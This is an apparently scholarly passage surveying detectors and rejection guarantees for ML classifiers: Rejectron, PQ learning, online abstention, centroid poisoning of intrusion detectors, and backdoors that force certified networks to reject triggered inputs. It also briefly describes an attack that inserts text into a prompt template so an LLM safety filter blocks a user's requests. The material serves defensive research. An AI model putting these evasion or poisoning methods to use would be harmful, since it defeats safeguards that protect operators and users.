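Checking the condition requires the clean image, which a deployed detector doesn't have. Researchers can check it in experiments because they made the attacked images themselves, but an operator can't use it to tell which decisions a proof covers.

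On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1, the simpler detector met the condition on 76.4% of successful attacks. When the attacks were designed with the detector in mind, that share fell to 9.0%, although the detector still caught all of them. The 76.4% is therefore not a lower bound for other attacks, whereas a certificate in the usual sense holds for any attack.

Using the largest estimate from several searches raised the two figures to 93.5% and 98.0%. A larger L′ also raises the rejection threshold, and this added 2.0 percentage points to the false alarm rate. The condition still depends on the unseen image.

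### The adaptive test

Because the detector flags small margins, Rui Zhang and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that takes 100 steps to search within ε for a misclassified image with the largest possible margin. On CIFAR-10, the detectors caught all of these attacks at all four budgets. On ImageNet, the simpler detector caught 87.4% of them at ε = 0.1, compared with 99.5% for the standard attack. The centroid detector caught at least 97.2% at every budget.

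At most 2.8% of attempted attacks on ImageNet both fooled the classifier and got past the simpler detector. With the centroid detector, at most 0.9% did.

The test probably understates the risk. The simpler detector rejects an input when its own ten-step attack changes the answer, rather than comparing the margin with a fixed threshold, so an attacker should look for an image on which that attack fails. It can fail because the margin is large or because the gradients point the search in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues tested their similar rule by looking for wrong answers that the system's internal attack failed to change. The adaptive attack of Rui Zhang and colleagues doesn't include the defender's search in its objective, so the low evasion rates may not hold against an attack that includes it.

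### Guarantees that clean inputs pass

A detector could also come with the opposite guarantee, that it won't reject clean inputs. Every alarm would then indicate an attack, but some attacks might go unnoticed. Rui Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier detector, the Certifiable Taboo Trap, as offering this guarantee. Shumailov et al. (2020), who designed it, instead claim in *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* that it is guaranteed to detect attacks of certain ℓ∞ sizes, assuming that training and test data have the same distribution.

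In tests by Rui Zhang and colleagues, two versions of the Taboo Trap rejected between 1.1% and 6.4% of clean images, so any guarantee for clean inputs does not fully hold in practice. Against a multi-step attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the looser version caught 24.3% of attacks while wrongly rejecting 6.4% of clean images. The centroid detector caught all the attacks while wrongly rejecting 3.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Taboo Trap because its designers' claim is about ℓ∞ changes.

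It is trivial to guarantee either that a detector rejects every attack or that it accepts every clean image, but guaranteeing both may be impossible. If two clean images lie within ε of each other and the classifier gives them different classes, each could also be an attacked version of the other. A detector that catches every attack must therefore reject both, even though both are clean.

At the budgets in these tests, real photographs of different things are usually far enough apart to allow both guarantees. The main obstacle is the classifier, whose decision boundaries lie much closer to ordinary images than they need to. A detector that must catch every attack then has to reject those images too, unless better training moves the boundaries further away.

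## Rejectron, an algorithm with guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

The certificates in the previous section don't cover attacks that exceed the perturbation budget, such as the spammers' coloured rectangles. Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, has no such budget. Its guarantee covers every possible set of test inputs, including one that an attacker picks after studying the classifier. But it needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it can determine which to reject.

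### Why a fixed detector is not enough

Suppose an operator trains a classifier and a detector and then leaves both unchanged. An attacker who finds one input that the detector accepts and the classifier gets wrong can send it repeatedly, and the system will be wrong every time. Good performance on ordinary inputs doesn't prevent this, because the attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. Blocking exact duplicates doesn't help much, since changing one pixel slightly makes a new input.

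A detector cannot always prevent such mistakes while still accepting ordinary inputs, as Goldwasser and colleagues show with an example about intervals. Suppose each input is a number, and the right answer is "positive" inside some unknown interval and "negative" outside it. If the system has 1,000 training examples and all are negative, the interval could lie in any gap between two neighbouring examples. A detector that rejects inputs in all the gaps rejects nearly every new input, including the ordinary ones. If it accepts them, an attacker who knows where the interval is can send only numbers from inside it.

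The system can avoid this problem by examining test inputs in a batch. Only a few ordinary inputs should fall into each gap, so if 100 of 1,000 test inputs fall into one gap, the system can reject that gap and keep classifying inputs elsewhere, without finding out whether those 100 are positive. In gaps with three test inputs or fewer, it can answer "negative" every time. The interval fits inside only one of these gaps, so this causes at most three errors.

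### PQ learning

Write P for the distribution of training inputs and Q for the distribution of test inputs, which may be anything. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that one unknown function gives the right labels for both, and that it belongs to a known class of functions, such as all intervals. From n labelled examples of P and n unlabelled examples of Q, the system must produce a classifier and a rejection rule. This is PQ learning, and it succeeds if, with high probability,

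(share of inputs from P that the system rejects) + (share of inputs from Q that it accepts and gets wrong) ≤ γ.

The designer can make the tolerance γ as small as desired by supplying enough examples.

The first share is the false alarm rate. It might seem more natural to limit rejections on Q as well, but no algorithm can do that for every Q. If the attacker sends only inputs whose labels the training data leave open, the system can avoid errors only by rejecting nearly all of them. What one can prove is that

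rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the distance is 0.3, one can draw an input from Q by drawing one from P and replacing it with probability 0.3. A rejected input is then either a replacement or an original draw from P. If the system rejects 2% of inputs from P, it therefore rejects at most 32% of inputs from Q.

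A different bound applies to inputs that are at most three times as common under Q as under P. Rejections of these inputs can make up at most 3 × 2% = 6% of everything drawn from Q. Most of the other rejections must therefore be of inputs that were rare in training, which can be unfair. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of commercial face classifiers that are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because of their training data. Rejecting those faces more often would also do harm, so the researchers recommend collecting more varied data or not using machine learning at all.

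Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, assign a fixed penalty to each rejection, as Chow's rule does. When the distribution changes from P to Q, the usual bound on the loss then increases by at most that penalty times the total variation distance between P and Q. With a penalty of 0.2 and a distance of 0.3, the increase is at most 0.06.

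### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

Rejectron first trains a classifier h on the labelled examples. It then searches the same class of classifiers for one that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on as many as possible of the test inputs not yet rejected. If these disagreements cover more than a fraction γ of the test inputs, Rejectron rejects those inputs and searches again. Otherwise it stops.

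In the interval example, suppose the 1,000 negative training examples lie between 0 and 40 and between 60 and 100, so h always answers "negative". Of 1,000 test inputs, 820 are spread among the training examples, 100 lie between 40 and 60, and 80 lie between 100 and 130. γ is 5%.

1. The best rival answers "positive" between 40 and 60. It agrees with h on all the training examples and disagrees on 10% of the test inputs, so Rejectron rejects that range.
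2. The next rival answers "positive" between 100 and 130 and disagrees on 8% of the test inputs. Rejectron rejects that range too. No single rival could have covered both ranges, because an interval that includes both also includes the negative examples between 60 and 100.
3. If no remaining gap holds more than 10 test inputs, the best rival disagrees on at most 1%, and Rejectron stops.

The error bound holds because the true labelling function is a possible rival. It belongs to the class and agrees with h on every training example, and it disagrees with h exactly where h is wrong. If more than 5% of the test inputs were accepted but misclassified by h, the search would have found a rival with at least that much disagreement and continued.

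False alarms are rare because the rejected region never contains a training example. Each round rejects more than a fraction γ of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/γ rounds, and a short list of classifiers describes the whole region. If a region has such a simple description and contains none of n random training examples, it is unlikely to contain many new ordinary inputs. This holds whatever the attacker sends, so it limits how many unaltered inputs an attacker can get rejected.

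The guarantee limits the rate of errors, so an attacker can still cause up to 50 errors in a batch of 1,000 inputs when γ is 5%. That may be good enough against bulk spam, but it is little use against an intruder who needs to succeed only once.

### How many examples the guarantee needs

The number of examples depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. They can give any two numbers all four combinations of labels, but no interval can contain the outer two of three numbers without the middle one. If δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, Goldwasser and colleagues set

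γ = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

and prove that the false alarm rate is at most γ and the error rate on future inputs from Q is at most 2γ.

For intervals with δ = 1%, the limits with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test inputs are 13% for false alarms and 26% for errors. With a million of each, they fall to 1.5% and 3.1%. A separate theorem covers a single batch that the attacker picks with full knowledge of the classifier. Because this theorem doesn't cover later inputs, its limits are tighter, at 7.6% for both rates with 10,000 examples.

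Ignoring logarithms, the rates are of order √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning, with P and Q equal, achieves d/n. Cutting the limits to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many examples, rather than 10 times as many. The square root arises because the rounds can add up to 1/γ classifiers to the rejection rule, so the rule's complexity is about d/γ and its false alarm rate is about d/(γn). Lowering γ reduces errors but raises false alarms, and the two rates are equal when γ is √(d/n).

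No algorithm can improve on this in general. For every d, Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class and a pair of distributions for which any learner's expected errors and false alarms add up to at least a constant times √(d/n), even if the learner has unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

Guarantees are much weaker when labels are noisy. Suppose the best classifier in the class is wrong on up to 2% of inputs from both distributions. For some problems, no learner can bring the expected sum of its error and false-alarm rates below √(0.02/8), or 5%, however much data it has. Rejectron's guarantee is far weaker than this limit. Even with unlimited data, it allows errors on up to 44% of test inputs and false alarms on up to 80% of ordinary ones.

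### The test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on eight lower-case handwritten letters, with 7,000 training images of each. Half of the first test set was 24,000 ordinary letters. For the other half, a simulated attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel in each copy by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. The second test set had capital letters instead of the copies.

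The experiments compared Rejectron with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns during training when to abstain. SelectiveNet's error rate on the capitals was only 0.81%, but it also rejected 21.08% of ordinary lower-case letters. On the test with repeated mistakes, its error rate was 76.78%, which presumably covers only the copies. Ordinary letters made up more than half of what SelectiveNet accepted, and it got almost all of those right, so its error rate on the whole test set must have been below 50%.

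The experiment tested a simple form of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that doesn't use the training labels. It trained a classifier to tell training images from test images and rejected those that looked most like test images. On both test sets, with a suitable threshold, it had a low false alarm rate and made few errors on the images it accepted. But this attack was unusually easy to spot, because 24,000 of the images were near copies of eight. Thousands of different mistakes would be harder to tell from ordinary letters.

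### Finding the rival classifier

To find a rival, Rejectron builds an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each training example, labeled by h, and one copy of each accepted test input, given the opposite label from h's. Disagreeing with h on one training example then adds more errors than agreeing with h on all n test inputs, so the classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset is the best rival.

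The theory assumes a training procedure that always finds that classifier. Since some labels in the artificial dataset are deliberately wrong, often no classifier fits them all, and finding the one that fits best is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers.

Kalai and Kanade (2021) show in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that a weaker procedure, a reliable learner, is enough. A reliable learner must produce almost no false positives and miss only slightly more true positives than the best classifier without false positives in the class. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, splits the inputs by the label h gives them. In each part, it uses the reliable learner to separate test inputs from training inputs with almost no false alarms, and rejects the inputs it identifies as test inputs.

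The split is necessary. Suppose the classifiers are straight lines through the centre of a plane. The training inputs are two opposite points, u and −u, and the test inputs also include another opposite pair, v and −v. The training labels don't determine the labels of v and −v, so the system should reject both. But every line through the centre that separates points at all puts v and −v on opposite sides, so no single line can flag both. The points that h labels positive include only one from each pair, and a line can separate those.

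Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that a PQ learner can be used for reliable learning, so the two tasks are equally hard. Both appear to be harder than ordinary learning but easier than learning with arbitrary label errors. For example, conjunctions, which are rules that require several conditions at once (such as "contains a link and comes from an unknown sender"), are easy to learn when P and Q are equal. But a fast PQ learner for them would also solve the long-standing open problem of learning rules that join several conjunctions with "or".

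The guarantee is also usually vacuous for large neural networks. Their VC dimension is typically at least as large as their number of weights, so √(d/n) is above 1 for most training sets. In practice, such a network can learn to disagree with h on almost any input outside the training set, including ordinary ones.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) deals with this by comparing two groups of classifiers. One group is trained to disagree with the original classifier on the suspicious inputs, and the other is trained to disagree with it on fresh ordinary inputs. If the first group disagrees more often, the suspicious inputs probably come from a different distribution. Instead of copying every training example n + 1 times, the paper's test, the Detectron, gives each of m test inputs a weight of 1/(m + 1), which has the same effect.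 The Detectron can work with as few as ten test inputs, but its result applies to the batch as a whole.

### Rejecting a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) formalized this kind of verdict in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. The system either rejects the entire batch or accepts it and returns a classifier. It must accept if Q equals P, and any classifier it returns must have an error rate of at most γ on Q. Both requirements must hold with high probability. These are the only requirements, so the system may reject a batch because of a change that would have caused no errors.

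This allows fast algorithms that need no perfect training procedure, provided that the training inputs follow a standard distribution such as a Gaussian. The main method compares the moments of the training and test inputs, where moments are averages of products of up to k features, such as means and correlations. If the moments match closely, any polynomial of degree k has nearly the same average on both sets. The system fits a polynomial to the training labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so a small squared error on training inputs implies a small one on test inputs. The method works for classes that low-degree polynomials approximate well, including linear classifiers and small decision trees. Klivans and colleagues prove that any such learner for convex sets needs time exponential in the number of features, while ordinary learning needs time exponential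 only in roughly the square root of that number.

A few extreme inputs can change a high-degree moment a great deal. Goel, Shetty, Vasilyan and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, point out that the moment test can therefore reject a batch even if its total variation distance from the training distribution is far below γ. They fix this by removing outliers first. If the average of some squared polynomial is much larger on test inputs than on training inputs, then almost all the inputs on which it is largest must be outliers, so removing them discards few ordinary ones. The resulting algorithms accept batches whose distance from the training distribution is of order γ.

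This procedure removes individual inputs, so it also led to the first PQ learners that run in polynomial time for a fixed γ on several basic classes, again with Gaussian or similarly simple training data. They are still slow when the labels are noisy. For linear classifiers, the exponent of the running time grows roughly as 1/γ⁴, so halving γ multiplies the exponent by about 16. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a newer PQ learner for functions that low-degree polynomials bound closely from above and below.

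### The 2026 equivalence

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting a whole batch is as hard as judging every input separately, although it looks easier. The equivalence holds up to polynomial factors, if the training distribution can be arbitrary. Researchers already knew that a PQ learner can do the job of a batch learner. The new proof turns any batch learner into a PQ learner.

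If the batch learner accepts, the system can use its classifier on every input. If it rejects, it has distinguished Q from P using some number m of inputs. Suppose we start with m training inputs, which the learner would normally accept, and replace them with test inputs one at a time. The learner rejects noticeably more often once all m are replaced, so at least one replacement must cause at least 1/m of the total change. Fixing the other m − 1 inputs at that point gives a way to predict, slightly better than chance, whether a single input came from P or Q.

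A technique called boosting combines many of these weak tests to divide the space of inputs into regions. It stops dividing a region once the batch learner accepts there, or once nearly all the inputs in it come from one of the two distributions. The system uses the batch learner's classifier wherever the learner accepts. It rejects inputs in regions with almost nothing but test inputs, which causes few false alarms. In regions with almost nothing but training inputs, it can give any answer, because PQ learning counts only errors on Q. An operator who also wants correct answers on ordinary inputs can mix some of them into the test batch, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest.

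The hardness results for PQ learning therefore apply to batch learners too. For linear classifiers, reaching an error rate of γ is at least as hard as learning a region bounded by about 1/γ linear classifiers. As of May 2026, no one knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for learning a region bounded by even two. The problem remains hard even if every input lies some distance from the boundary. Assumptions about the training data, like those the fast algorithms of 2024 rely on, are therefore hard to avoid.

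Another solution is to let the learner request the label of any point before the test inputs arrive. Klivans, Patel and colleagues give a fast PQ learner of this kind for linear classifiers. Suppose the boundary passes through the origin and every input x has length 1. The label then depends on the sign of w · x, where w is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The learner uses the labels of random points to compute an estimate ŵ of w. If ŵ is within 0.1 of w, then ŵ · x and w · x differ by at most 0.1. So whenever ŵ · x is above 0.1 or below −0.1, it has the same sign as w · x. The system rejects everything in between. If too many training inputs lie near the boundary, the algorithm transforms the space to move some of them away and repeats the process.

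With high probability, this learner never makes a mistake on an input it accepts, so an attacker has no mistake to repeat. The learner also doesn't need a batch of test inputs. But someone has to label the points it constructs, and for photographs, a random point would look like static and have no correct label.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems have to answer each input as it arrives. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a stream in which each input is either drawn from a fixed distribution or chosen by an attacker, and the system doesn't know which. The system answers or abstains, then receives the correct label. A wrong answer always counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was drawn from the distribution. The system relies on these labels instead of the batch that Rejectron uses, since the attacker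 can't cause the same mistake again once the system has seen it corrected.

Goel and others had shown that a system that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can keep its expected errors over T rounds to order d² log T, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge, the total must be at least of order √T for some class with a VC dimension of 1.

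In their construction, the attacker divides the stream into about √T blocks, each with inputs from a different distribution. One of these distributions, picked at random, is the ordinary one, but it can't be identified from the stream, so each abstention has a chance of about 1/√T of being an error. Answering also risks errors. In each block, about one input in √T is positive, and earlier blocks don't help identify it, so until it appears, every answer has a chance of order 1/√T of being wrong. Over T rounds, either choice leads to order √T errors.

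*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowledge of the distribution. For any chosen α up to 1/3, the algorithm gives about T^(3α) wrong answers and abstains wrongly about d²·T^(1−α) times, so a larger α means more wrong answers and fewer wrongful abstentions. The table uses α = 1/4, which makes both grow at the same rate in T, and omits constants, logarithms and factors that depend on d.

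| Setting | Order of total errors | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Known distribution, any class of finite VC dimension | log T | 14 |
| Unknown distribution, VC dimension 1 | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Unknown distribution, linear classifiers in the plane | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Unknown distribution, any class of finite VC dimension | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |

The result in the last row assumes an attacker who fixes all the inputs in advance. Yu and Blanchard prove a similar bound against attackers who react to the system's answers, but only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. It is not known whether the bound extends to every class of finite VC dimension. They also prove that some tradeoff between wrong answers and wrongful abstentions is unavoidable. For one class with a VC dimension of 1, some attacker can force any system into an expected 31 wrong answers or 500 wrongful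 abstentions over a million rounds. Their guarantees hardly change if the system receives labels only for the inputs it answers.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the search for rivals to systems that take a series of actions, such as self-driving cars. The system learns from recordings of an expert and also receives recordings from the new environment that show the situations the expert met but not the expert's actions. It stops as soon as one of a small set of rival policies, all consistent with the original recordings, would act differently.

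## Attacks that move the threshold or force rejections

The learners in the previous section use test inputs, including an attacker's, to decide what to reject. Many deployed detectors do something similar when they use new inputs to update their record of what is normal. An attacker can exploit these updates to shift the accepted region until it includes an input the detector would previously have rejected. Other attackers try to make a system reject so many inputs that it becomes useless, and neither attack requires the classifier to give a wrong answer.

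### Dragging the centre towards an attack

Kloft and Laskov analysed one of the simplest detectors that keep learning in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), and more fully in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). The detector treats each input as a point and tracks the centroid, which is the mean of the points it has accepted. It accepts a new point within a fixed distance r of the centroid, then includes that point in the mean. Several intrusion detection systems have used this method because it is fast.

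Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept an input A that lies outside the accepted region. The attacker knows the detector and its data but can only send new inputs. In a poisoning attack, the attacker sends inputs that the detector accepts and that move the centroid towards A. Each input works best at the edge of the accepted region, at distance r from the centroid in the direction of A. An input further out would move the centroid more, but the detector would reject it.

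If the detector starts with n points and keeps everything it accepts, the first attack point moves the centroid by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points, the centroid has moved by

r · [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≤ r · ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k. Those areas add up to ln(n + i) − ln(n), which equals ln(1 + i/n). The attacker therefore needs at least n · (e^D − 1) points to move the centroid by D times r. If A is 3r from the original centroid, the centroid has to move 2r, which takes about 6,400 points when n is 1,000. Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance.

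### Why forgetting old data helps the attacker

A detector that never discards old data points adapts more and more slowly. Network traffic changes with the time of day and the programs people run, so practical detectors usually keep only a fixed number n of points and drop one whenever they add another.

In the simplest version, the detector subtracts one copy of the current mean for each new point. Every attack point then moves the centroid by r/n, so i points move it by r · i/n. The table compares the two detectors for n = 1,000, assuming the attacker sends all the new inputs.

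| Distance the centroid must move | Attack points needed if the detector keeps everything | Attack points needed if it keeps 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3r | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5r | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Dropping a random point gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov conclude that dropping the oldest is no safer. Dropping the stored point nearest to the new one limits how far each replacement moves the mean, but the attacker can choose which point to replace and place the new one as far from it as possible while it is still the nearest. In simulations with 100 stored points, the mean again moved at a steady rate, and faster when the data had more dimensions.

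Kloft and Laskov explain the effect of dimension with a rough calculation. If n equal balls fill an accepted region of radius r, each has a radius of about r · (1/n)^(1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 points, that is 0.1r in two dimensions but about 0.95r in 100 dimensions. In high dimensions, even the nearest stored point is far away, so replacing it moves the mean almost as much as an attack point moves it in the simplest version.

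### Limiting the attacker's share of traffic

These figures assume that no ordinary inputs arrive during the attack. Suppose instead that a share ν of new inputs comes from the attacker, and that the ordinary ones are centred on the original centroid. When the centroid has moved by D times r, an attack point pushes it r/n further, while an ordinary point pulls it back by D · r/n on average. The push and pull balance when ν = (1 − ν) · D, so the expected shift can never exceed

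r · ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centroid by about 0.05r, one with 20% by 0.25r, and one with half by r. Moving it by 2r takes two thirds of the traffic, however long the attack lasts. A detector that never discards old data gives a weaker guarantee, because moving its centroid takes exponential effort but a patient attacker eventually succeeds.

The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every ordinary input. As the centroid moves, however, ordinary inputs on the far side fall outside the accepted region and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard, which restores an earlier, safe version of the detector if the false alarm rate exceeds a limit α. If ordinary inputs are also spread symmetrically along the direction of the attack, the expected shift is at most

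r · [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.058r, compared with 0.053r when the detector accepts every ordinary input. But if α is too low, the safeguard would keep updates off almost permanently. An attacker might also trigger the safeguard on purpose to stop the detector from adapting to real changes in traffic.

Limiting an attacker's share can also be difficult. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a defence for industrial control systems that counts suspicious probes from each source address over 60 seconds. After more than five, it limits the source to one packet a second, and after more than ten it blocks the source for five minutes. The paper notes that an attacker can get around the block by changing addresses. Per-source limits therefore don't cap the total share of an attacker who has many sources.

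Kloft and Laskov keep the radius r fixed because updating it automatically would give attackers another target. Conformal thresholds have the same weakness if an operator keeps recalibrating them on unchecked inputs. In the earlier example with 1,000 calibration scores and a 1% tolerance, an attacker who gets ten extremely high scores into the calibration set can make the detector accept almost anything.

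### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on requests recorded over ten days at a research institute's web server. They used 2,950 ordinary requests and 69 attacks based on 20 known exploits, and represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. They set the radius to give a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

The detector in the first test kept 250 requests and dropped the one nearest to each new arrival. The attacker sent all the new requests and had to build each one from real bytes. The attacker joined pieces of ordinary requests and put them in a part of the message that the server ignores. These constraints slowed the attack to roughly half the speed given by the r/n formula. Even so, replacing between 2% and 35% of the stored requests was enough to get an exploit accepted.

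So few points were enough because the exploits were already close to the accepted region, between 0.058r and 0.179r outside it. At these distances, keeping all the data hardly helps the detector. For a shift of 0.179r with n = 1,000, the attacker needs 196 points if the detector keeps everything and 179 if it keeps only 1,000 points. The exponential growth in the number of points needed matters only for attacks that look very different from ordinary traffic.

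Limiting the attacker's share was more effective. According to the formula, the attacker needs 5.5% of the traffic for the nearest exploit and 15.2% for the farthest. In simulations of the simplest forgetting rule, the attack using the nearest exploit failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%, and the attack using the farthest failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Few attackers could supply 15% of the traffic to a busy website, but doing so may be easy on a quiet one.

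### Forcing a certified classifier to reject

A system that computes a certificate for each input needs a fallback for when certification fails, such as asking a person or using a simpler model. An attacker can try to cause that failure.

An attacker can force rejections without tampering with the training data. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* points out that certified robustness checks also reject harmless inputs, and that small changes to an input can trigger a rejection even when they cannot change its class. Suppose the system rejects inputs with a certified radius below ε, and an image lies 1.5ε from the nearest decision boundary. Moving it by ε towards the boundary leaves it in the right class but only 0.5ε from the boundary, so the system rejects it. Only images at least 2ε from the nearest boundary are safe from this attack.

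*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) described a more powerful version in which the attacker interferes with training to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen pattern called the trigger. The network behaves normally until someone adds the trigger to an input, and then the certificate fails.

One of their examples is a self-driving car that asks the driver to take over when it cannot certify its reading of a road sign. A supplier could sell the manufacturer a network with a backdoor, and a small sticker on a sign would then disable self-driving in every one of the manufacturer's cars that passed. Another is an app store that sends apps to human reviewers when it cannot certify that they are free of malware. An attacker could hide the trigger in a code library that many apps use and overload the reviewers.

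### Planting the backdoor

A certificate here holds if the lower bound on the predicted class's score is above the upper bounds on all the others. In the "direct" attack by Lorenz and colleagues, the attacker trains the network and adds a penalty on images with the trigger:

max(0, smallest value of [lower bound of the true class − upper bound of class i] over the other classes i).

Suppose the lower bound for the true class is 2.0 and the upper bounds for two other classes are 1.5 and 0.5. The smallest gap is 0.5, so the penalty trains the network to reduce it. Once the gap reaches zero, the proof fails and the penalty disappears. Two other terms in the training loss keep the network accurate and certifiable on images without the trigger.

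In the "indirect" attack, the victim trains the network and the attacker only contributes data. The attacker adds images with the trigger and random labels, equal in number to 1% of the ordinary training images. Since the labels follow no pattern, the network cannot learn a stable answer for these images. Its class scores for them then tend to be close together, and the proof fails.

Lorenz and colleagues tested both attacks on the MNIST digits and the indirect attack on German traffic signs. The trigger was a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the top left corner. The table shows the percentage of images with a certificate, for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.02 on the digits and 0.005 on the signs. Certified training here means training the network to make the proofs easier.

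| Images and training method | Without trigger, no attack | Without trigger, after attack | With trigger, no attack | With trigger, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training, poisoned data | 87.5 | 86.6 | 88.3 | 15.6 |
| Digits, adversarial training, poisoned data | 92.1 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 15.7 |
| Digits, certified training, poisoned data | 97.3 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 33.8 |
| Digits, network trained by the attacker | 97.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 14.6 |
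| Signs, ordinary training, poisoned data | 46.7 | 38.4 | 47.3 | 13.1 |
| Signs, adversarial training, poisoned data | 62.5 | 56.4 | 63.1 | 17.5 |
| Signs, certified training, poisoned data | 83.2 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 40.8 |

On the digits, the victim would see almost no difference in tests on images without the trigger. The attack is easier to notice on the signs, where ordinary training lost about eight points on such images, but a victim without a clean network for comparison might not notice the drop.

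The attack needs little poisoned data. In a separate test on digits with ordinary training, poisoned images equal to 0.5% of the training set lowered the certified share of triggered images from 88.3% to 8.9%, and 1% lowered it to 3.5%. The table lists 15.6% instead of 3.5% for what appear to be the same settings, so results may vary considerably between training runs.

Poor accuracy on images with the trigger could reveal the backdoor if the victim tested some. An attacker who controls training can keep that accuracy high by adding a term to the loss. The resulting network classified 98.6% of triggered digits correctly but certified none of them at a budget of 0.05, compared with 94.8% certified by a clean network.

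The final version of the paper, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023), reports that poisoning 1% of the data can make a model reject up to 100% of inputs with the trigger. In the earlier results, poisoning had this effect only at budgets of 0.04 and 0.05, on networks that would have rejected about two thirds or more of images without an attack.

Certified training at large budgets resisted the attack, but the outcome was arguably worse, because the system would have accepted wrong answers with valid certificates. At a budget of 0.05, 93.6% of triggered digits still had a certificate. But average accuracy on triggered digits across the five networks with certified training, one per budget, was only 8.8%, about the same as guessing, so most of the certified answers must have been wrong. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this kind of training rewards stable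 answers so strongly that the network gives an arbitrary label and keeps to it.

### Why the usual measure misses the attack

Robust accuracy with detection counts rejecting an altered image as a success. A backdoor that makes the system reject every triggered image doesn't change how it handles the original images, so the score stays the same.

The perturbation budget also hides the attack. The white square changes only 16 pixels, but it can change them by the full brightness range, so a test limited to changes of up to 0.02 would never include this trigger. The penalties that Chen and colleagues assign to rejecting slightly changed images would reveal some degradation attacks, but they would miss this backdoor for the same reason.

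### Countermeasures

Lorenz and colleagues tested three existing backdoor defences on poisoned digit networks. Fine-pruning removes units that are rarely active on clean images, since a backdoor may depend on them, and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. Removing three quarters of the units in the last hidden layer raised the share of triggered images that were certified from 15.6% to 38.0%. The backdoor still worked, since the share for clean images was 90.8%.

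Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that would make the model give images of every class the same label. It found nothing, because this backdoor has no target label. Trojan network detection reconstructs suspicious inputs and looks for unusual changes in the class scores. It also failed, because the scores of all the classes changed by similar amounts.

All three defences examine the network and do not use the inputs it rejects in operation. A sudden rise in rejections would be a warning sign, and a reviewer might notice the same white square on all the rejected images. The operator could then block that pattern while retraining the network. Finding a trigger hidden in a code library would probably take longer.

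Attackers can also force rejections in language models. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack on safeguards, the filters that block unsafe requests. The attacker inserts short, harmless-looking text into the template that a user's software adds to each request. The safeguard then wrongly blocks most of that user's requests. The attacker finds the text with a gradient-based search and does not need to poison the safeguard's training data.

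### How much the fallback can handle

The damage from forced rejections depends on what the system does next. Lorenz and colleagues describe the average cost of an input as

cost of the model + a · cost of the fallback,

where a is the share of inputs that the model rejects. A model may take a few milliseconds and a person at least a few seconds, so the second term can quickly outweigh the first.

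Suppose a system handles 10,000 inputs a day and its reviewers can check 500. The certified digit network from the table fails to certify 2.8% of ordinary inputs, which gives the reviewers 280 cases a day. It rejects 66.2% of inputs with the trigger, so once about 350 of the 10,000 inputs carry it, the reviewers have more than 500 cases a day and a backlog grows. If every input carried the trigger, they would have 6,620 cases a day.

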